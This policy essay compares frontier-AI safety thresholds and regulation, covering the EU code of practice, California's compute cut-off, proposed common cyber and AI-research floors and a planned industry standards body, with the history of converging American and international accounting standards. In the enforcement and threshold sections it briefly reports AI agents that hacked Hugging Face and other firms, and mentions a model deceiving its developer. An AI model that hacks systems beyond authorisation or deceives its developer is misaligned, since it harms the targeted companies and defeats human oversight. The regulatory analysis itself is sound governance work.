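The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are broadly worded, so a voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out a way to meet them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's chapter on safety and security a minimum standard that goes far beyond what companies were doing at the time. Companies that sign the code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove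 compliance in another way.

*Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) prescribes more content than SB 53 does. Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For these, they must define measurable risk tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. In most cases, they must also use methods at least as good as the state of the art. This is a shared standard of a kind, but it changes as the field advances, and signatories can disagree about what the state of the art is.

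Companies still write their own tiers. METR has published a fill-in template for the code, with headings that include risk identification, estimated timelines for reaching higher tiers, the resources of evaluation teams and the use of outside assessors. In an earlier version, METR included sample wording for an unacceptable cyber tier, describing a model that carries out sophisticated attacks autonomously, and explained that developers could customise it because the code didn't prescribe any wording. A developer could replace the sample with a much weaker tier and still include every heading.

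The EU code's rules on outside evaluation are stricter than California's but have two exceptions. According to CSIS, a signatory doesn't need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or if it can't find adequate experts. The second exception could matter a lot in biology, where few people have both the expertise and the necessary clearance. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the code's working groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", while industry objected that the rules went beyond the AI Act even with these exceptions.

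Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report on the risks it identified, its analysis and its safeguards, according to the law firm BCLP. The report must also justify the decision to release the model and include samples of test prompts and the model's responses. A regulator with two such reports could make many comparisons that outsiders can't, such as whether the companies gave their models similar tools and marked the answers equally strictly. The public gets summaries at most, so the code probably helps the Commission compare developers more than it helps anyone else.

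Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed the code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still comply with the AI Act but can show compliance in another way, so one large developer is outside the common format.

### Enforcement by the Commission

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models, restrict or withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. The fines also apply to breaches of duties set by the law itself, so a vague framework protects a company less than it does in California. The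 Commission would still have to show that a company's risk assessment was inadequate, with no numerical level to measure it against.

The first test of these powers concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three other firms. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reported in October that the AI Office was looking into both developers and that lawyers disagreed about whether the act applied, partly because it exempts research. By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies, and formal investigations could begin that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If they go ahead, the Commission will examine two companies over similar events at the same time, which could reveal more about how their safeguards compare than their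 published frameworks do.

### The Hiroshima questionnaire

The G7's Hiroshima process produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs a questionnaire on how organisations apply the code. This questionnaire is the purest template, since every organisation gets the same questions, on subjects such as how it classifies risks, tests its systems and handles incidents. Organisations answer in their own words, and the OECD publishes the answers.

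In September 2025 the OECD reviewed the first twenty sets of answers. It found a wide variety of methods for evaluating risk, and larger technology companies tended to describe more advanced practices. The review is a useful survey of what organisations do, but it can't show whether the larger companies had better practices or just gave fuller answers, since they have more staff to write them. Identical questions make it easy to find the matching passages in two responses, but the answers may still be hard to compare. If one company reports "extensive red-teaming" (attempts by testers to make a model misbehave) and another reports 400 hours of it, the reader can't tell which did more. Asking for the number of hours would have settled that, but it wouldn't have shown how well the testers used them.

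### Models below the computing cut-off

All of SB 53's duties depend on the 10²⁶ cut-off, which counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Using Epoch AI's estimates from May 2026, CSIS found only three models above the cut-off (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. On those estimates, the act would have covered models from two companies, xAI and OpenAI.

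Developers usually keep their training figures secret, but on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed some of the company's in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that the largest models may still have taken more than 10²⁶.

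The cut-off can therefore put similar models under different rules. If one company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and a more efficient company trains an equally dangerous one with 8 × 10²⁵, only the first has to publish a summary of the risk assessment for its model. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but a developer can shorten or drop a voluntary report without breaking the rules on transparency reports. The gap also grows as algorithms improve. If they became twice as efficient every year, training a model as capable as the first would take 10²⁶ operations after one year and 5 × 10²⁵ after two.

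Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs misses some capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Even with a lower threshold, California might not have required that incident to be reported. A hack that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion of damage is reportable there only if the model also deceived its developer in the way the act describes.

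Anthropic has recommended a cut-off of 10²⁵ since June 2026, although it expects this to affect its own models more than most competitors'. By Epoch AI's count, this cut-off would have raised the number of covered models from three to about eighteen. The EU already uses 10²⁵, and its AI Office can designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk. But a low cut-off can also cover models that are no longer near the frontier. The drafters of the EU's safety chapter said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had written the chapter for only 5 to 15 providers and doubted that 10²⁵ would remain suitable.

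California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definition of a frontier model by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The act requires it to consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. At present they mostly can't, and their estimates of Anthropic's training compute were too high. The department can only advise, so the threshold will stay at 10²⁶ operations until the legislature changes it.

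## The convergence of American and international accounting standards

After 2005, European companies became easier to compare with one another, but American companies continued to use American standards. From 2002, the American and international standard setters, FASB and the IASB, tried to remove the differences between their rulebooks, a project known as convergence. They were better placed to succeed than AI developers are, because each board had permanent staff and controlled its own text. They produced one nearly identical standard, on revenue, and only partly agreed on two other major subjects, leases and loan losses.

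### The Norwalk Agreement

The FASB and IASB met in Norwalk, Connecticut, on 18 September 2002. In *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002), they pledged their best efforts to make their existing standards "fully compatible" as soon as practicable and to coordinate future work to keep them compatible. They planned to remove some individual differences quickly and to address the rest through larger joint projects. They also promised to encourage the bodies that interpret their standards to coordinate, because identical standards can come to mean different things if different committees interpret them.

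The boards changed their approach in 2006. According to IAS Plus' *Updated IASB-FASB convergence agreement*, they decided that reconciling two standards was a poor use of resources when both needed significant improvement, and that they should write new common standards instead. This was sensible but harder, because the boards now had to agree from scratch on how to measure something.

Convergence had powerful supporters. According to the Journal of Accountancy, Paul Volcker, who chaired the trustees overseeing the IASB, wanted a consensus on clearly defined principles. From 2008 onwards, G20 leaders called for a single set of global standards. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, also had a practical reason to support convergence, because it required foreign companies listed in the United States to reconcile their profit and equity to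 US GAAP, and the European Union was planning a similar requirement for American companies. In November 2007 the SEC dropped its requirement for foreign companies that used the IASB's standards.

Ending the reconciliations saved companies money but cost readers some evidence, such as the large gap between GlaxoSmithKline's two figures for its net assets.

### Why the United States did not adopt IFRS

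In 2007 the SEC's chair, Christopher Cox, asked why a foreign company listed in the United States should be able to choose between IFRS and US GAAP when an otherwise identical American company could not. In August 2008 the SEC approved a "roadmap" under which it would decide by 2011 whether to require IFRS for American companies from 2014. Lehman Brothers collapsed less than three weeks later, and the SEC turned its attention to the financial crisis.

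For *Political Ideology Shapes Reporting Regulation* (2025), Becker, Daske and colleagues interviewed Cox, four other former commissioners and nine senior staff members about what happened next. Republican commissioners wanted to let American companies choose IFRS. Democratic commissioners feared such a choice would be irreversible and associated IFRS's greater discretion with deregulation. The SEC's staff suggested a compromise called "condorsement", in which FASB would bring existing American standards closer to IFRS and decide whether to endorse each new international one, but no option won a majority. The interviews took place in 2019, long after the events, and Cox's successor, Mary Schapiro, declined to take part. However, Becker and colleagues checked the recollections against public records.

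The staff's final report, published in July 2012, ran to more than 125 pages and made no recommendation. *SEC Releases Staff Report on IFRS Work Plan*, in Accounting Today, notes that the vast majority of participants in American markets opposed making the IASB's standards directly authoritative. Minke-Girard (2012), an SEC official, described the findings in *Remarks Before the 2012 AICPA Conference on Current SEC and PCAOB Developments*. The staff found that American laws, regulations and private contracts refer to US GAAP throughout, that IFRS was underdeveloped for insurance, extractive industries and companies whose prices a regulator sets, and that companies in different countries applied it differently. They also worried about the IASB's parent body relying on voluntary contributions from large accounting firms.

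That parent body, the IFRS Foundation (2012), replied that the United States was part of the funding problem. Given the size of its economy, the country should have contributed just over £4 million a year, but the foundation expected to collect only £1.3 million in 2012. Yet Americans held 20 to 25 per cent of the seats on the foundation's bodies. The foundation also pointed out that the SEC's staff had not judged either set of standards better.

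Control over the standards mattered at least as much as money. Luis Aguilar, a Democratic commissioner, told Becker and colleagues that the SEC could intervene if FASB went wrong but might have no meaningful influence over IFRS. The IASB could not have answered that objection by drafting better standards.

### Revenue and leases

The FASB and the IASB published their joint revenue standard in May 2014. FM magazine's *FASB, IASB release historic revenue recognition standard* estimates that it replaced more than 200 pieces of industry-specific American guidance. The standard also added detail that the international rules had lacked. The IASB's chair, Hans Hoogervorst, called it "fully converged".

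Suppose a phone company sells a handset and two years of service for $1,200. Sold separately, the handset would cost $600 and the service $900. Under both sets of standards, the company divides the $1,200 in the same proportions, so it reports $480 of revenue when it hands over the phone and $30 a month for the next 24 months. The boards probably found revenue easier to agree on than other subjects because most of the information needed, such as the price and what the seller has promised, is in a contract.

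The word "probable" still has two meanings in the joint standard. A company can normally apply the standard to a contract only if it is probable that the customer will pay. Under IFRS, probable means more likely than not. Under US GAAP it means likely, which accountants often take to be a chance of about 75 per cent or more. A contract with a customer who has a 60 per cent chance of paying would therefore meet the IFRS test but fail the US GAAP one.

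The boards agreed to put most leases on the balance sheet, but not on how to report the expense. US GAAP still separates operating leases from those that resemble a purchase, while IFRS treats nearly all leases the same way for the company using the asset. Rent on the machine lease at 89 per cent is $171,000 a year for seven years. An American company that kept the old percentage cut-offs, as the new standard allows, would call it an operating lease and report the $171,000 rent as its expense each year. A company using IFRS would spread the $890,000 asset evenly over seven years, at about $127,000 a year, and add 8 per cent interest on the remaining debt. Its expense would be about $198,000 in the first year and $140,000 in the last. Both companies would report $1,197,000 in total, but the one using IFRS would look less profitable at first and more profitable later.

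### One loan under two standards

Before the financial crisis, both American and international standards required banks to wait for evidence that a loss had occurred before reporting it. Critics argued that this had delayed the reporting of predictable losses, according to ICAEW's *Accounting for Credit Losses*. The boards agreed that banks should report expected losses instead, but could not agree on how much to report at the start. *Expected-Loss-Based Accounting for Impairment of Financial Instruments* covers their joint and separate proposals from 2009 to 2016.

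Under US GAAP, a bank reports the losses it expects over a loan's whole life as soon as it makes the loan. The international standard, IFRS 9, sorts loans into three stages, as described in *Financial stability implications of IFRS 9* (2017) by the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system. In stage 1, the bank reports only the expected losses from defaults that may happen in the next 12 months. If the risk of default has increased significantly since the loan was made, the loan moves to stage 2 and the bank reports expected losses over its remaining life. Stage 3 is for loans that are already impaired, and the bank reports lifetime losses for these too.

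Suppose a bank lends $1 million for five years, with full repayment at the end. Each year, the borrower has a 2 per cent chance of defaulting if it has not already done so, and the bank would lose $400,000 in a default. Ignoring interest and discounting, the expected loss for the first 12 months is 0.02 × $400,000 = $8,000. The chance of a default at some point in the five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6 per cent, so the lifetime expected loss is about $38,400.

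A year later, the borrower's business has weakened and the yearly chance of default is 3 per cent. The expected loss for the next 12 months is now $12,000. For the remaining four years it is (1 − 0.97⁴) × $400,000, or about $45,900.

| | Allowance under IFRS 9 | Allowance under US GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| When the bank makes the loan | $8,000 | $38,400 |
| A year later, if the risk is still 2% | $8,000 | $31,100 |
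| A year later at 3%, if the bank judges the increase not significant | $12,000 | $45,900 |
| A year later at 3%, if the bank judges the increase significant | $45,900 | $45,900 |

On the first day, the American allowance is almost five times as large for the same loan and forecast. If the loan then moves to stage 2, the two allowances are equal, but the IFRS bank has to take a charge of $37,900 that year, compared with $7,500 for the American bank. An investor who looked only at that year's charge would think the IFRS bank had lost much more.

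Both boards had a reasonable case, and both positions fit their shared aim of reporting expected losses earlier. The interest on a new loan already compensates the bank for the expected risk, so reporting the whole lifetime loss on the first day makes a fairly priced loan look bad. But a bank that expects to lose money in year four arguably shouldn't wait for the borrower to weaken before it tells investors. The boards spent much less time agreeing on the aim than choosing a measurement, and they never agreed on the measurement.

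The third and fourth rows of the table also show that two banks can differ under IFRS 9 alone, because a judgment about the word "significantly" nearly quadruples the allowance. The word works like a capability threshold in a safety framework. In a letter, the ESRB (2023) reported that 9.1 per cent of EU banks' loans, about €1.8 trillion, were in stage 2, the category that depends on this judgment, and asked for amendments to parts of the standard that affect discretion and comparability.

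### Keeping converged standards together

A week after publishing the revenue standard, the boards set up a joint group of companies, auditors and investors to discuss problems in applying it (FASB and IASB, 2014). The group could raise problems but not issue guidance, so each board still had to decide whether to act. If one board amends its text and the other does not, the standards begin to diverge again.

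The wider convergence project has lost urgency. In *SEC May Reconsider Foreign Companies' Use of Global Accounting Standards in US*, Dennis Beresford, a former chair of FASB, told Ho that the boards still cooperate but that convergence "no longer seems to be an imperative". He thinks the SEC should seriously consider bringing back reconciliations. In September 2025 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, warned that the SEC might review its 2007 decision to drop them if the IASB did not get full and stable funding. FASB continues to work with individual countries, and *FASB, ASBJ to advance accounting standard-setting cooperation* (Umesh, 2026) reports on FASB's 36th meeting with the Japanese standard setter.

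### The case against more uniformity

Full convergence might not have been the best outcome for readers anyway. Fang, Iselin and Zhang (2017), in *Consistency As a Path to Comparability*, model a regulator who decides how far two firms must use a common accounting method. Each firm's report contains its true profit and some error:

Report = true profit + m × common error + (1 − m) × own error

The regulator chooses m, the share of profit that each firm must measure by the common method. That method produces the same error in both reports, while each firm's own method produces an error unrelated to the other firm's. The model also assumes that the errors are unrelated to the firms' true profits and that managers don't bias their reports.

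When two firms' reports contain the same error, a reader may be able to use one report to correct the other. Fang and colleagues give the example of a toothbrush maker and a mouse-pad maker that both value their stock as if they sold the oldest items first. When prices rise, this method understates both firms' costs. If the mouse-pad maker's profit looks surprisingly high, a reader may suspect inflation and mark down the toothbrush maker's profit as well. But a shared method that suits the average firm may measure a particular firm badly, so each report can become less precise.

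The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The two firms' true profits are unrelated, and true profit, the common error and each firm's own error all have a variance of 1. The last column gives the variance remaining in a reader's estimate of one firm's true profit after the reader has seen both reports.

| Share measured by the common method (m) | Error variance in each report | Reader's remaining uncertainty |
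|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Going from 0.5 to 0.7 makes each report noisier, but the reader still gains a little because the errors are more alike. Going to 1 leaves the reader worse off than at 0.5. Part of the benefit of mixing comes from the assumption that every firm blends two methods whose errors partly cancel, so a real regulator can't use the model to decide where to stop. The model also doesn't support leaving the choice to the firms, because each would ignore how its method affects what readers learn about the other.

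In the model, common methods help less when firms in an industry already move together, since readers can learn about one from another. They also help less when a firm is volatile, because readers then depend more on a precise report from that firm. Fang and colleagues tested these predictions on 11,152 annual earnings announcements by American firms from 1996 to 2013. They used De Franco's comparability measure and estimated investors' uncertainty from the prices of share options two days after each announcement.

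On average, a rise of one standard deviation in comparability went with a fall of 1.35 percentage points in expected volatility, about 3 per cent of its mean. The association was 35 per cent weaker for firms whose shares moved with their industry one standard deviation more closely than average, and 91 per cent weaker for firms one standard deviation more volatile than average. Both patterns fit the model. The results held when the researchers used the 2008–09 financial crisis and waves of mergers as outside sources of variation, though a crisis might also change how investors read accounts. All the firms were American, so the study doesn't test what happens when two national rulebooks merge.

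The trade-off is probably milder for AI developers. A company normally publishes one main profit figure, so a common accounting method replaces the company's own. A developer can publish its scores on both a shared test and its own test, and the main drawback is the extra work.

### Electronic filing

Companies' reports may also become more comparable without a new standard, if companies copy one another. To do that, they need to see each other's reports, which used to be difficult. In the late 1970s, an American company's annual report took 12 to 18 working days to get from the SEC's mailroom to its public reference room.

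*Centralized Electronic Disclosure System and Financial Statement Comparability* (Li, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) examines what happened when 28 countries and regions put company filings in a central online database. It uses 259,775 annual observations from 1992 to 2017 to compare firms before and after each launch with firms in places that had not yet made the change. It measures comparability by how close a firm's accruals, the gap between its profit and its cash flow, were to those of other firms in its industry. After the databases opened, comparability rose by about 23 per cent of its average level.

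The rise was largest in competitive industries that relied heavily on outside finance and absent in industries with neither feature. That fits the researchers' explanation that firms learned from their rivals and tried to make themselves easier for investors to value. The effect was also stronger where a regulator ran the database.

The timing makes the result less certain. Twelve EU countries opened their databases between 2007 and 2011, soon after the switch to IFRS and, in some of them, new enforcement. Tests with false launch dates found no effect, which is reassuring, but they can't fully separate the databases' effects from those of the other reforms. Accruals could also have become more similar because firms copied rivals' methods that didn't suit them, which would be uniformity rather than comparability. Li and colleagues also cite a study by Dhole and others, who found that comparability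 fell after American regulators required companies to tag their figures so that computers could read them.

AI developers have already copied many of one another's headings. A central database that recorded each test's version, token budget and number of attempts would give them a more useful template, and outsiders could check whether they followed it.

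## Proposals for common AI thresholds and a shared standards body

AI developers have no equivalent of FASB or the IASB, so nobody is responsible for aligning their thresholds. In 2026, Anterola and colleagues worked out what common thresholds might look like. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic began planning a standards body that year, and policy groups in the United States proposed that the government align the thresholds.

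Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor, a minimum threshold with a fixed test that all developers would share, though each could be stricter. For cyber and biological risks, they try to translate all of the companies' wordings into a single unit, the harm a model would be expected to add in a year, rather than choose one company's wording.

### Expected harm

The calculation starts with one kind of attack:

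Expected harm = attacks per year × chance of success × harm per successful attack

The researchers calculate this for a world with the AI model and a world without it, then subtract the second figure from the first. They add up the differences across all kinds of attack.

The last step is to multiply by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the company's own servers and roughly 0.5 for public access with safety filters. It is 2 for open weights, meaning model files that anyone can download, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. For access limited to vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for hostile states, which can pose as legitimate companies. It is almost zero for models used only inside the company.

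A small invented example has two kinds of attack:

| | Attacks per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing without AI | 1,000,000 | 1% | $2,000 | $20 million |
| Phishing with AI | 1,500,000 | 1.2% | $2,000 | $36 million |
| Ransomware without AI | 1,000 | 10% | $1 million | $100 million |
| Ransomware with AI | 1,200 | 15% | $1 million | $180 million |

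With public access, the model adds $16 million of harm from phishing and $80 million from ransomware, or $96 million in total. If it were available to download, it would add $192 million. If vetting reduced exposure to 0.01 for both kinds of attack, the model would add about $1 million. A regulator that tolerated $10 million a year could tell the developer to cut exposure to about 10 per cent of its level under public access (10/96), and an auditor could check whether the vetting and filters achieved that.

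This makes OpenAI's cyber threshold, which describes an ability, comparable with Google DeepMind's, which describes added harm, by treating ability as one input to the harm estimate. It also estimates harm after restrictions on access, a point that Google DeepMind's wording leaves open.

### Where the numbers come from

The researchers filled in the formula for a model as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview. With public access, it would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. As a download it would add $135.8 billion, and with vetted access $0.32 billion. To get below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of public access. Most of the inputs are the researchers' own guesses, which they acknowledge:

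| Input | Basis |
|---|---|
| Cybercrime without AI, $500 billion a year | Outside estimate, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion |
| How that total divides among ten kinds of attack | Guess, adjusted so that the parts add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attacks due to AI, from 2 to 20 per cent depending on the kind | Guess |
| Chance that an AI-assisted attack succeeds | AISI's result of 6 in 10 for two kinds of attack on large companies, and guesses for the rest |
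| Release multipliers | Guess |
| Help that AI gives to defenders | Set to zero |

The 6 in 10 figure comes from an undefended simulated network, so it is probably too high for real companies. When the researchers instead multiplied the chances of getting through each stage of such an attack, they got about 8 per cent. They call the sevenfold gap an open question.

Other choices make the total too low. The calibration attributes to AI only the losses from extra attacks. For phishing, that means 16 million more attempts, of which 12 per cent succeed, each costing $10,000, for a total of $19.2 billion. If AI also raised the success rate of the 80 million existing attempts from 10 to 12 per cent, phishing would add $35.2 billion.

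Anterola and colleagues rely mainly on the conclusion that public access to such a model would add more than $1 billion of harm a year. This conclusion holds even after large adjustments. If defenders' own AI cancelled three quarters of the harm from low-skill attacks, the total would still be $30.7 billion. But $1 billion is 0.2 per cent of the harm from existing cybercrime, so almost anything that helps criminals slightly would exceed it. (The $1 billion figure comes from California's definition of a catastrophe, which applies to a single incident, not a year's total.) On the same calibration, a model that never completes AISI's network attack adds $49.9 billion. The harm estimate therefore doesn't justify setting a threshold at the point where models begin to complete the attack. The researchers acknowledge this and defend their cyber floor on other grounds.

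### A floor for cyber

The proposed floor uses AISI's 32-step network attack, with 100 million tokens per attempt and the same supporting software for every model. A model reaches the floor if, over a number of attempts fixed in advance, it completes the whole attack at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero. No model had completed the attack before 2026, so Anterola and colleagues regard the first completions as a real change in what AI can do. They prefer this threshold to a minimum success rate such as 5 per cent because they would have to justify choosing 5.

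A single lucky attempt is enough for a model to reach the floor, even though the rule uses a confidence interval to prevent this. The lower end of the exact interval it uses is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. One success in ten attempts gives a lower end of about 0.25 per cent, so the model reaches the floor.

Whether a model reaches the floor therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has an 18 per cent chance of reaching it in ten attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and a 64 per cent chance in fifty. Fixing the number in advance would at least treat all companies alike. Requiring the lower end of the interval to exceed 5 per cent would remove most of the luck, and a model would then need three successes in ten attempts. GPT-5.5's two successes in ten, the result the researchers use, would fall short. One success proves that a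 model can sometimes complete the attack, so the stricter rule is better only if the aim is to find models that do so with some regularity.

GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had reached the floor three months before Anterola and colleagues proposed it. It would now be most useful for covering developers who are some way behind the leaders and have no cyber threshold of their own. For the leaders, the researchers sketch two higher levels, which are finding new vulnerabilities and breaking into well-defended targets, both without human help. They think AI systems have already reached the first level for open-source software, where one group of agents found 203 previously unknown flaws.

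A model that reaches the floor "triggers enhanced safeguards", but the researchers don't specify which ones. They also say the floor should inform companies' thresholds, not decide releases. Two companies could accept the floor, agree that their models had reached it, and still release them with very different protections.

### Why there is no floor for biology yet

Anterola and colleagues looked for a biological test that models had not already mastered, that several companies had validated, and that covered an attack from beginning to end, but they found none. The Virology Capabilities Test covers only part of the process, models have nearly mastered the written questions about planning, and outsiders can't repeat the trials Anthropic ran with human participants.

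The harm formula also has much less data for biological attacks than for cybercrime. Cybercrime produces victims, insurance claims and breach reports, which people can use to check their estimates. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to provide useful data on the number per year, the chance of success or the harm per success. Experts have to estimate how likely a hypothetical attacker would be to get through each stage, and they have no data to test those estimates against.

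The structure of the calculation is also contested. Multiplying one probability for each stage assumes that each stage has only one way through. If an attacker has three independent ways through a stage, each with a 10 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 27 per cent (1 − 0.9³). Such alternatives weaken the argument that physical work will stop most attackers, and the researchers add that laboratory automation may make the physical stages easier.

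Under the proposal, setting a floor would require experts to estimate how much a model improves the chance of success at each stage, with a range for each estimate. A computer would then draw thousands of combinations from those ranges. The floor would apply if the overall chance of success more than doubled in at least a tenth of the combinations, and if the improvement came from the physical stages and not just from better planning. Estimates for the physical stages don't exist yet. A European research consortium led by FAR.AI, with SaferAI responsible for the risk modelling, is trying to produce better evidence.

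The three companies' biological thresholds share more wording than their cyber thresholds do, but only the cyber floor is ready to apply, because it has a test.

### A floor for automated AI research

If AI models do much of the work of building their successors, their abilities could grow faster than anyone can prepare for. There is no particular attack to count, so the companies define their thresholds by the speed of progress. These are the wordings that Anterola and colleagues compared:

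| Company | Threshold for automated AI research |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at double the rate expected without significant help from AI, where automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling |
| OpenAI | A generational improvement, such as from its o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
| Google DeepMind | Use of the model to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

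Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds use very different numbers but can require the same amount of extra progress. Under Anthropic's, a company that progresses at twice the normal rate for a year makes two years' progress, so it gains an extra year. Under OpenAI's, a company that progresses at five times the normal rate for three months makes 15 months' progress, so it also gains an extra year. The two match only if OpenAI's "several months" means three. If it means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two extra years.

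Anterola and colleagues take the faster rate as the common floor, which is progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Google DeepMind's wording gives no number, so it is compatible with this floor. However, a company could progress at four times the trend rate for two years, gaining six extra years of progress, without ever reaching the floor. The floor also wouldn't help with the case currently in dispute, since Anthropic privately estimated that AI had sped up the company's progress by a factor of just under two.

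The researchers measure progress with Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and can absorb new ones as models master the old. For each company, they calculate a normal rate from a fixed period, either 2018 to 2024 or 2024 alone. A baseline that moved with recent models would rise along with any steady acceleration, and the floor might never apply. They then take the company's newest leading model and an earlier one released at least three months before:

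Rate of progress = (new score − earlier score) / time between releases

They tried this on Mythos Preview, using scores they read from Anthropic's own version of the index. Mythos Preview scored 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored 145, a gain of about 43.6 points a year. For the normal rate, they used two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were 16 points and 357 days apart, or about 16.4 points a year. The ratio is 2.7, well below the floor of five, which Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach.

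A ratio of 2.7 is nevertheless above Anthropic's factor of two. This doesn't prove Anthropic had crossed its own threshold, because the period was 134 days rather than a year and the company may have used more computing power as well as more AI labour. The normal rate also depends on just two models, so an error of two points in either score would noticeably change the ratio. Still, this is the only one of the three domains in which an outsider can use mostly public figures to apply one formula to every company.

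The formula uses release dates, which companies control. Suppose a new model is 30 points better than its predecessor after 134 days, just enough to reach the floor. If the company delays the release by another 30 days, the measured rate falls to about four times normal, even though the company has been using the model internally all along. Anterola and colleagues accept that auditors might have to see unreleased models. They also note that the measure is retrospective, since a new model's contribution to research appears only in its successors' scores.

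### The standards body planned by three companies

A floor needs an organisation to maintain the test and decide who has to take it. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported on 24 September 2026 that the three companies were planning an organisation that would operate without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed its work with the other two on 15 September. The companies hoped to launch the organisation by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and it doesn't appear to have launched by early December.

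The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic is modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. 李, who gives the most detailed account of the plan in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, adds that it would specify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. That could bring it close to setting the wording of thresholds, which the Seoul pledge left to each company.

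The working group had not settled whether the body would run tests itself. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up. The companies also had not explained what would happen to a member that broke the rules. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them from the business because American law requires most of them to join and the SEC supervises it. A voluntary AI body could not enforce its penalties on a company that chose to leave.

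The companies originally wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, and adds that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

### Proposals from Washington

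Five days after the report about the standards body, President Trump published a voluntary pledge called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the pledge, which is also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). Its four elements are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and federal legislation could follow (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026).

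The pledge mainly standardises headings. Its audits could do more, but only if the auditors had a common standard to apply. For instance, METR counted no capability thresholds in Nvidia's framework, and an auditor can't check whether a company has respected a threshold it never set. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the pledge as a path towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

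*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) objects that "a handful of powerful developers write their own" rules, and makes a non-binding proposal for the federal government to set a public hazard scale. The standards agency NIST, the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly define levels of danger and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would be modelled on the department's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels that set out how laboratories must contain germs. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

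The hazard scale is the only one of these plans that would set the consequence of reaching a level. Its weak point is the timetable, which would give the agencies six months to publish the levels. They could define a dangerous biological model in that time, but they would lack a suitable test for one, the same problem that stopped Anterola and colleagues. Without a test, someone would still have to make the judgments that companies make now, though at least the same person or body would make them for every company.

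| | Headings | Wording of thresholds | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floors by Anterola and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes, except in biology | "Enhanced safeguards", unspecified |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Yes, for incident reports | Possibly | Yes, if it sets testing standards as planned | Not yet explained |
| Joint Commitment | Yes | No | Only through audits | No |
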